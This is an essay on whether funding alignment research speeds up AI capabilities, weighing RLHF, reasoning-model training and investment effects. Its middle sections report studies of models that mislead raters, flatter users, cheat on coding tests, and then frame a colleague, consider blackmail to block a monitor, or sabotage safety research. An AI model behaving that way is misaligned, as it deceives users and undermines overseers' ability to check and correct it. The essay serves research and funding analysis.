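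All these results come from models of companies that calculate their best move. Experiments with human subjects are rare. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last.

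The researchers had announced in advance that they expected players to act more safely when the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and a test of the players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. But the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so, other things being equal. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers made these last two comparisons after the planned ones had failed, so both need to be repeated.

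Risk compensation requires people to notice a change in risk and respond to it. In this experiment, a large difference in risk had little visible effect, which is weak evidence that r may be lower than models of perfectly rational developers imply. But the players chose a private risk in a short game, whereas an AI company has staff whose job is to calculate how much risk it can take without consequences. The experiment fits better with Gan's emphasis on competition, because players who saw a rival cut corners did so themselves regardless of the level of risk.

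### Whether safety and capability can be separated at all

Some people think alignment can't be separated from capabilities. If an AI system is more useful because it does what people want, they argue, then alignment is a capability, and nobody can advance one without the other. One commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* observed that a model which ignores every instruction is neither useful nor aligned. Researchers in the field don't seem to believe in a strict separation either. In the article's survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, respondents generally rejected the claims that alignment research should not be done if it has some probability of advancing capabilities, and that the two goals are mutually exclusive. Another commenter complained that both claims are so extreme that rejecting them commits a person to very little.

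The objection is right about many methods as a whole but weaker when applied to their parts. In post-training, developers teach a model to answer questions and also teach it not to give dangerous answers. A commenter pointed out that teaching it to answer arguably makes the model more useful and more dangerous, while teaching it not to give dangerous answers makes it slightly less useful and less dangerous. Both can use the same algorithm with different data, as when Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Another commenter gave the example of an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. A developer can have it consider whether the action will work, whether it is ethical, or both. The ethical check takes a little extra time and the rest of the system serves either purpose, so a funder could pay for work on the check even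 if companies are already building the rest.

A method with a negative tax may make AI systems more useful on average and still leave a friendly superhuman system much harder to build than a dangerous one. A commenter on the article made this distinction, and the authors accepted it. They replied that they were hoping for methods powerful enough to move the whole field towards safe systems, because the world was going "full steam ahead" anyway. That reply also bears on additionality, because if companies will pursue every useful method regardless, a grant adds little acceleration but may also add little safety.

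Funders can assess differential safety value without cleanly dividing research into two kinds. The objection would defeat this approach only if every project produced safety and acceleration in the same proportion, which the examples above make hard to believe. However, almost any method that makes AI more valuable will attract some investment, so K will seldom be zero for this kind of work. With equal additionality and no misleading signals, the formula gives a positive result whenever B is greater than K/(1 − r). If developers use up 40% of the safety gain, a project has to remove about 1.7 times as much risk as it adds. If they use up 80%, it has to remove five times as much.

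## Which failures product-driven alignment fixes and which it leaves

A funder needs to know which failures a project fixes to estimate B, the risk that the project would remove if developers went on as before. Sorting failures by who would notice them helps.

Visible failures, such as an ignored instruction or an invented citation, are the ones that customers run into and that lead them to complain or try a rival. Hidden failures look like good work to the people who rate the model, as when it argues persuasively for a wrong answer. Rare failures appear only in unusual or high-stakes situations, such as when an AI agent gets a chance to disable the system that monitors it. Ordinary use seldom produces such situations, so a model with no recorded failures can still fail badly in one.

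Commercial pressure works well on visible failures. InstructGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, which gave customers a better product. Commercial pressure fixes a hidden failure only if the consequences reach someone who can trace them to their source. A bug in billing software eventually produces wrong invoices, and the buyer demands better software. A subtle mistake in policy advice or safety research may never be discovered this way.

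Rare failures are hard to fix even for a company that wants to fix them. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation in ten million. A test of 100,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of turning up an example. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 50 times a week. The company would soon hear of it and could train against it if each case did limited harm, but if the first case were a catastrophe, the company would have no chance to learn from complaints beforehand.

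Whether a failure is hidden or visible depends on the user's tools and expertise. A better tool for checking answers makes some hidden failures visible, and a professional programmer will notice mistakes that a hobbyist misses.

### Errors that raters miss

In their 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues distinguished between tractable problems, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would require something other than RLHF, though they called the distinction soft. They counted careless or biased raters as a tractable problem, along with raters who can't see everything relevant. In one experiment, for example, people judged a robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object.

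Two of the problems the survey lists as fundamental cause hidden failures. People judge difficult work badly even with all the information in front of them, and a model can mislead them. In one study the survey cites, raters with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. A reward model learns what people approve of, so training favours anything that raises approval, whether or not it improves the answer.

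Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this with human subjects in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the question-answering task, they used two reward models, one fitted to general chat preferences and the other to people's judgements of such arguments. 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, the models were right about as often as before, but the evaluators approved their work more often, including when it was wrong.

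| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators seemed diligent. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

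Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had hoped to build on this work but found serious problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training program cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, although the passages averaged about 5,000. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given no passage, so its scores could reflect only how good the argument sounded, not whether the answer was right. The model being trained usually had no way to find the right answer either. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, each resulting model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

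They then reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF (guessing would give 50%). With the passages cut again, accuracy was barely better than guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Computing costs limited them to this one setting, and they did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They found milder truncation in the programming task and did not test how much it mattered.

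Wen and colleagues defended their design in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They replied that many companies cut long inputs to save computing power, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters have no time to read long documents. But their original paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard practice.

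The numbers in the table are therefore a poor guide to how a well-funded company trains a chatbot today. They may be a better guide to work that nobody can check, because even the best raters, like that reward model, would be judging arguments without access to the facts. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and they point out that this has already happened in commercial systems, through feedback from users rather than paid raters.

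### Failures that users reward

Sycophancy means agreeing with what a user believes or implies even when it is wrong. In 2023 it was unclear how much RLHF contributed to it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the conditions under which RLHF makes it worse.

Recall that RLHF in its ideal form multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward. Take a prompt in which the user says something false. Let p be the probability that the original model agrees, m₁ the average of e^(r/β) over its agreeing responses, and m₀ the average over the responses that don't agree. Training changes the probability of agreement by

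p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

So sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. With light training, this is true when agreeing responses earn a higher reward on average, which they will if the raters favoured agreement strongly enough. The change is smaller if the original model hardly ever agrees with the false claim, because the factor p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

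Average reward can be a misleading guide to heavier training, which can favour the highest-scoring responses even when they are rare. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and every correction receives a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing responses receive 0, but one in ten is unusually charming and receives 3. Agreement then averages only 0.3, and a developer who checked the averages would conclude that the reward model favoured honesty.

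| β (lower means heavier training) | Chance that the trained model agrees |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 71% |

The rewards in this example are invented, but Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen. In their experiments, reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. As a remedy, they derive a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. It otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would produce.

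OpenAI had run into this problem the year before. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

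OpenAI's usual measures of product quality did not catch the sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before the full release seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The checks a model had to pass did not include a test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the users' response. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and spent Monday restoring the previous version.

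Users' approval thus helped cause the failure, and their feedback after the release helped end it within days. The correction came quickly because the flattery was obvious. A milder tendency to agree with people might raise satisfaction ratings for years, and a company that trains on those ratings would have little commercial reason to look for it. OpenAI's main remedy was to promise to block releases over such problems even when users' ratings are good.

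### Cheating in training and what follows from it

Much of the newer reinforcement learning uses automatic checks instead of human raters, so a model can't raise its score by pleasing them. But it may find a way to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Code that passes its tests but doesn't work is useless to customers, so companies have good reason to reduce reward hacking where they can detect it. Research at Anthropic suggests that reward hacking can also lead to failures that customers would seldom see.

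MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models on coding tasks from the company's production training, some of which a model could pass by cheating. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety research, though nobody had rewarded them for any of this. This spread from a narrow bad habit to general bad behaviour is usually called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that models have learned from their pretraining text to associate cheating with bad intentions, so training them to cheat also brings out other bad behaviour.

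The most reliable remedy in the Anthropic study was inoculation prompting, in which researchers told the model in its training prompt that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but its behaviour elsewhere stayed much closer to normal.

Outside Anthropic, the results have been less consistent. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models readily learned to cheat when the prompt described how, but wider misalignment varied greatly between models and tests. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its own role by framing a human colleague for a compliance violation. One small model, which had learned about the cheats from specially written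 documents, framed the colleague in 65% of trials. The same model gave misaligned answers only 2.5% and 5.5% of the time on two sets of questions, so a company that tested it only with questions would have seen little sign of the problem.

Golechha and colleagues also noticed that with a KL penalty, the standard way to keep a model close to its original version, models more often cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Those models showed less misalignment beyond the cheating, but the cheating would have been harder to catch by reading their reasoning.

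Jose and Stastny got a clearer effect with a 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.3. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. Their misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight come from Petri, an audit in which one AI puts the model through invented scenarios and another grades the transcripts. The other two are the trading test and a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system. Five runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with inoculation prompting scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so the remedy may depend on the model or the training set-up.

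A prompt works only if the developer controls the training in which it appears. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to teach the model the same idea in advance, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training tasks. The model appeared to accept this. It spoke well of reward hacking, kept that view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models trained without the documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55.

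Documents could create a new association, however. Jose and Stastny wrote documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Models trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny think this kind of training can add a link but does not easily override one already formed in pretraining. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, with far less text than a company might use. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any alignment method that people evaluate by asking the model what it thinks.

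The most encouraging result for a funder is that models trained on a repaired version of the tasks, in which cheating no longer worked, did not develop the wider misalignment. A company that repairs its training tasks because customers want working code may therefore also prevent some rare failures, at no cost to the funder. This holds only for the cheating that the company finds. Inoculation prompting doesn't improve the product, because the model goes on cheating. It helps mainly in situations that customers seldom encounter, although it takes so little effort that a concerned company might use it anyway.

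### What automated researchers can fix

If a failure has a good test, AI systems can now do much of the work of reducing it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to work on:

- sycophancy
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals
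- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the material it is reading
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would read the literature and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and apply it to a small open model for about half an hour on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

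For each benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which stays low when a method works on only one benchmark. For example, a method that closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another has an ordinary average of 26% but a geometric mean of 10%.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and did better than no treatment in almost every Petri audit. But the failures did not disappear, and in two of the full-system runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

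Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. For each failure, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them, and an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

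Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to commercial practice. They asked Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet produced around 2,400 training examples that brought the early version's score on an audit of all ten failures to 65%. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%.

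Customers or regulators already complain about most of the ten failures, and all ten have tests. This is the main limit of the result, because a failure has no benchmark if nobody has thought of it or if it was too minor in earlier models to be worth measuring. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which allows far fewer attempts at a fix than half-hour training runs do. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which produced the misalignment in the Anthropic study. When they gave the agents only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

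The agents also did some reward hacking themselves. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of these was among the methods Chen and colleagues reported. They warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection would be a bigger problem.

Much alignment research has no benchmark. For instance, deciding whether an experiment shows that a model is safe takes judgement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that training AI researchers on human feedback isn't enough for such tasks, because human approval doesn't show that the work is correct. The two alternatives they see are to train on tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill to carry over, or to improve the feedback, for example by breaking a hard task into parts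 that people can judge. If neither works, automated research could contain systematic errors that nobody detects, and a company relying on that research might deploy a misaligned system.

### The stepping-stone argument

Paul Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF, written soon after ChatGPT's release, doesn't depend on RLHF solving these harder problems. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge the consequences of its actions, perhaps with AI help, and train it on those judgements. He expected this approach to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge, and because a system might behave well until it could overpower its overseers, when it would be too late to correct it. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to weren't interested in these difficulties because they thought learning from expensive human judgements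 was impractical for more ordinary reasons. He wanted to remove those ordinary obstacles.

Christiano argues that basic solutions have to come first. Researchers will struggle to persuade anyone to work on the failures of RLHF if nobody has built it or seen it fail, particularly while models still misbehave in much simpler ways. Building it also tests predictions that people could otherwise only argue about, and can show that some research is unnecessary. He thought much of the earlier alignment work would matter only if RLHF needed impossibly large amounts of feedback.

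Critics answer that RLHF hides problems by training away behaviour that looks bad and leaving behaviour that only looks good, so developers lose the warning signs. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train one with weak overseers and have stronger ones check the results. RLHF even makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models that mislead their overseers. He also doubts that leaving the warning signs in place would lead anyone to a more fundamental fix, because companies would remove them with cruder methods or adopt RLHF later.

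The evidence since then partly supports both sides. Training on Jose and Stastny's documents gave a model reassuring opinions but left it more prone to misalignment, as the critics feared. But the researchers discovered this by training and testing the model, much as Christiano recommends. His reply is weaker for a company preparing a release. Some of OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but the company went ahead because the model's scores were good. Being able to check more carefully helps only if somebody has the time and authority to do it.

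Another premise is that later methods reuse parts of RLHF. Examples are debate between AI systems and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate the next system. Both need a model that learns from scarce and expensive judgements, which RLHF provides. Both are also attempts at the better feedback that Bowkis and colleagues call for.

One objection is that RLHF fails once AI systems are beyond human judgement, so it is a first step in the wrong direction and may distract people from this problem. Christiano accepts that this would be a powerful argument if true, because most of the benefits he claims would disappear. But he thinks nearly all the reasons for expecting failure apply to systems above human level, and nobody has shown how far above. He considers it an open empirical question whether models will learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures,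 and thinks the existing arguments make this plausible but can't justify a probability of 90% instead of 50%. He also expects that researchers can fundamentally improve RLHF.

This leaves a window in which AI systems are somewhat better than people and improved human feedback still works. Funders should value the stepping stone highly if they think the window is long and that AI systems could do a lot of useful safety research during it, and much less if they expect it to last only a few months. The timing of the follow-up work also matters. Christiano concedes that debate and similar methods mostly didn't work well at the scale of GPT-3. He had expected interesting results from much smaller models and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He finds this the most compelling argument against the impact of his early work, since researchers could have worked on something else until others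 developed RLHF.

Christiano's remaining premise is that people who turn an idea into a working system learn which difficulties are real, and that this will help them with later methods even if those look nothing like RLHF. He thinks critics are too quick to dismiss plans as too complicated, because they have little experience of making complicated things work in small steps. He suggests that a field that avoided every problem whose solution would make AI useful would never learn to build anything.

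However, practice teaches people most when they can see whether they have succeeded. Someone who has reduced hallucinations by measuring them has learned less about failures that no test detects. If the automated researchers can try 150 methods against a benchmark in two days for a few dollars an hour each, human experience with that kind of work is also less scarce than it was in 2017. Experience in designing the benchmark, or in noticing that a good score is misleading, is probably still worth paying for.

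Christiano doesn't think progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and he wants researchers to explain which important failure each project addresses. He is particularly interested in getting correct answers in fields where overseers can't easily judge them, and in preventing failures that are too rare or too dangerous for developers to train on real examples. Commercial pressure does least to fix hidden and rare failures like these. Basic RLHF work was easiest to justify as a stepping stone when nobody had shown that language models could learn from human feedback. Every major developer can now train models this way, so anyone proposing to make a chatbot a little more helpful needs to name the later method that depends on that work.

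## How alignment research speeds up AI capabilities

Research that makes AI systems do what people want can also bring dangerous AI closer, and K in the formula stands for this harm. It can happen in at least four ways. The training can draw out ability that a model already has, as when InstructGPT answered requests that GPT-3 would only have continued as text. More useful products can attract customers and investors, as ChatGPT did, and their money pays for larger models. Other researchers can reuse the methods, as they did when they applied RLHF's training objective to mathematics and programming. People also carry ideas from one company to another. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for applying RLHF to language models, moved to DeepMind in 2019 and circulated a memo there in favour of scaling up language models.

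### Drawing out ability

OpenAI checked how much RLHF had added to GPT-4's ability by giving it the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams before and after the training. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed by up to 13 points in either direction. AP Chemistry, a test for American high-school students, rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. But the microeconomics section had only 30 questions, so that fall was a difference of four answers.

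OpenAI gave both versions of the model worked examples before each exam question, which showed the untuned version what to do. It left essays and other free-response questions out of the comparison because the way it asked them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The result is therefore little guide to how much tuning helps people who just type in a request. At least on exams, RLHF added almost nothing for a skilled user with a well-built prompt, but it made the same ability available to everyone else.

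In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common scale for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the estimated factor by which a model's training computation would have to increase to produce the same test score without the improvement. For example, if a tuned model scores as well as an untuned one trained with five times the computation, the gain is 5.

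Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from published results. For InstructGPT, they estimated that supervised tuning improved raters' preference for the model's answers more than a 30-fold increase in training computation would have, and that RLHF then improved it more than a further 130-fold increase would have. Together, these gains are equivalent to increasing training computation more than 3,900-fold. Davidson and colleagues call that figure overly optimistic, because RLHF trains directly for raters' approval. The gain was equivalent to a more than 130-fold increase on two summarising benchmarks and a test of truthfulness, but there was little or none on many other language benchmarks. They estimated that the added training used about 0.3% as much computation as pretraining, which is even lower than OpenAI's own figure.

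A huge gain can also mean that extra computation does little to improve scores on the test. Suppose that ten times the computation adds 10 points to a score. A method that adds 7 points then has a gain of 10^0.7, or about 5. If ten times the computation adds only 2 points, the same method has a gain of 10^3.5, or about 3,200. Making GPT-3 larger did fairly little to make raters prefer its answers, so almost any method that taught it to follow instructions would have an enormous gain by this measure.

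The exam scores and the figure of 3,900 describe older training, which made a chatbot obedient and pleasant, before developers used reinforcement learning on a large scale to improve reasoning. In August 2025, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied the same measure to the newer training. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had probably built from it. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating scores to training computation for OpenAI's other models and used it to estimate how much computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On difficult science questions, the answer was about 9 times as much. Estimates for other models and for mathematics tests ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models had probably needed less than 20% more training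 computation.

Some of this gain comes from letting the model think longer before it answers. Epoch AI compared two Claude models with and without extended thinking, and credited training and longer thinking about equally. Since the gains multiply, each contributes a factor of roughly 3. The estimates rest on guesses about which models are versions of each other, and they leave out other improvements made at the same time. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed no improvement, and the gains were generally larger where a computer can check the answer.

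A funder can convert such a gain into time. Epoch AI's later article, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess that better methods and data cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, a tenfold gain is worth a year of progress. It would be worth seven months if the rate were fiftyfold a year, and more than three years if it were twofold. The rate is very uncertain, partly because companies publish so little about the computation they use after pretraining. A year would be far too much to enter in K for a single grant, because someone else might have found the improvement soon afterwards and mathematics tests probably exaggerate its general value.

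### From RLHF to reasoning models

Whether any of the reasoning gain should count against alignment research depends on how much RLHF contributed to reasoning models. Their training closely resembles RLHF. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps RLHF's objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. A correct answer earns a fixed reward and an incorrect one earns nothing. The Tülu researchers trained with PPO, as OpenAI had for InstructGPT, and started from a model already trained on human preferences.

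*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents RLVR as a repair to RLHF. In RLHF, a model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. RLVR uses a checker instead, which is meant to prevent this, but it works only on tasks such as mathematics and code, not on those whose results are hard to verify.

Developers simplified the algorithm as well. PPO uses a separate network, the value model, to predict how well a response will score, so that training can reward results that are better than expected. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1, does without this network. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) explains, the model writes several answers to the same question and the algorithm compares them with each other:

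advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, with a KL penalty as before.

Research other than RLHF also contributed. PPO came from general research on reinforcement learning, where people used it for games and simulated robots. *Tulu 3* also describes RLVR as a simpler version of earlier methods in which language models bootstrap their own reasoning or learn from the results of running their code. Sequoia Capital's introduction to an interview with three of o1's developers, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, describes the model as combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.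 According to Gizbot's *ChatGPT was a happy accident*, Lightman was on a team trying to get models to solve high-school math competition problems when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

Even the mathematics work used human feedback, though. In a 2023 study, Lightman and colleagues had people mark about 800,000 individual steps in a model's solutions, then trained a verifier to predict the marks. The verifier then chose the best of many attempts at a new problem. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this method gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 8 over a verifier trained only on final answers.

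RLHF seems to be one of several sources of reasoning models, and its clearest contribution was probably practical. Paul Christiano recalls that OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models, completed in 2019, required significant new infrastructure. A company that had never run reinforcement learning on a large language model would have had to build something similar before training a reasoning model, though nobody can say how long that would have taken. An estimate of K that ignored this reuse would be too low, but attributing the whole tenfold gain to RLHF would make it much too high.

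Researchers also disagree about what the newer training does to a model. One test is to have the model attempt each problem many times. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@16 unchanged, it has made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the view that training improves reliability in this way, with evidence that it changes which answers a model gives without reshaping the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

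On the other side, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on small steps can give a model complex abilities it did not have before. This is plausible because errors compound across steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve about 0.1% of ten-step problems, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve about 35%.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or strengthens existing ones, because in chess they could control everything the model had learned. They pretrained small models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied reinforcement learning to puzzles with known solutions. On easy puzzles, this mostly strengthened correct moves the models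 were already likely to make. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, though it reinforced some wrong moves too. Pass@1 (success in a single attempt) rose throughout, while pass@16 (at least one success in 16 attempts) hardly changed for the larger models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the current consensus as a similar middle position, in which the training sharpens what a model can already do and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

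Even pure sharpening can be a large practical advance. A model that finds the right answer once in a thousand attempts is useless to somebody who can't tell which attempt succeeded. The newer training also gives companies another place to spend money, whereas tuning InstructGPT was a small one-off expense. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that large-scale reinforcement learning follows the familiar pattern of more computation giving better performance. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI concentrated on scaling up the training after pretraining for GPT-5, using a smaller model, and used less computation overall than for GPT-4.5. Shen and colleagues found that the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for one of their chess models.

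### People and ideas

RLHF may have sped up AI before it worked on language models, by giving safety researchers a reason to want better ones. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Dario Amodei, who oversaw OpenAI's early RLHF work and later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to take it beyond simulated robots. He told her in 2019 that he needed a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. His safety researchers worked with Alec Radford, who had developed the first GPT, to train larger and larger models, up to GPT-2. Amodei then pushed for the huge increase in scale that produced GPT-3.

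Hao reports that GPT-3 convinced DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, to put more resources into language models. Irving had already argued for scaling there in a memo. Christiano himself thinks that the involvement of safety-minded people in training language models is a better argument that they did harm than anything about RLHF.

This channel is the hardest to quantify, because an idea is hard to trace once everybody has adopted it. A funder can at least ask whether a project needs a more capable model than currently exists, since that need would give its researchers a motive to build one.

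### The $10 billion dispute

The most detailed public argument about the investment channel was in early 2023, in the comments under Christiano's defence of his RLHF work. Christiano had written that RLHF was not yet important to AI companies' profits, since training on good examples worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of that effect to RLHF.

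Christiano at first thought it totally unreasonable to credit ChatGPT with $10 billion of investment. He argued that the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders, the invention of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and many other things would then deserve as much credit, and together they would explain far more investment than there was. He later noticed that this argument was flawed, because the variances of independent causes add up, not their sizes. If AI investment could easily have been $100 billion higher or lower, there is room for a hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each, because 100 × 10² = 100².

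Habryka explained his $10 billion estimate of ChatGPT's impact by first estimating total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including large companies' internal spending. He thought this total might vary by about 50% from year to year, with half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depending on which products succeeded. ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8–20% of that amount, which seemed reasonable to him for the biggest AI product in years. After seeing how fast ChatGPT's user numbers had grown, he raised his estimate by half.

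Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he accepted an increase of 2–5%. They still disagreed about how much sooner this would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Christiano guessed one to two weeks, or less than one if the extra money lasted only a year. Taking everything into account, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka put the acceleration at 8 to 16 weeks.

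| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT's success | At least half | Modest, since supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect |
| Effect on investment | About $10 billion more | Mostly the same money, sooner |
| Value of that money for reaching AGI | 3–5 times that of average AI investment | About average |
| Acceleration from ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |

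The difference in the third row accounts for most of the gap in the fourth. Habryka believed the new money would go to companies trying to build general AI, whereas much of the total went to ordinary applications. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka raised the estimate further because ChatGPT might have greatly intensified the race and because he expected the increase in investment to last.

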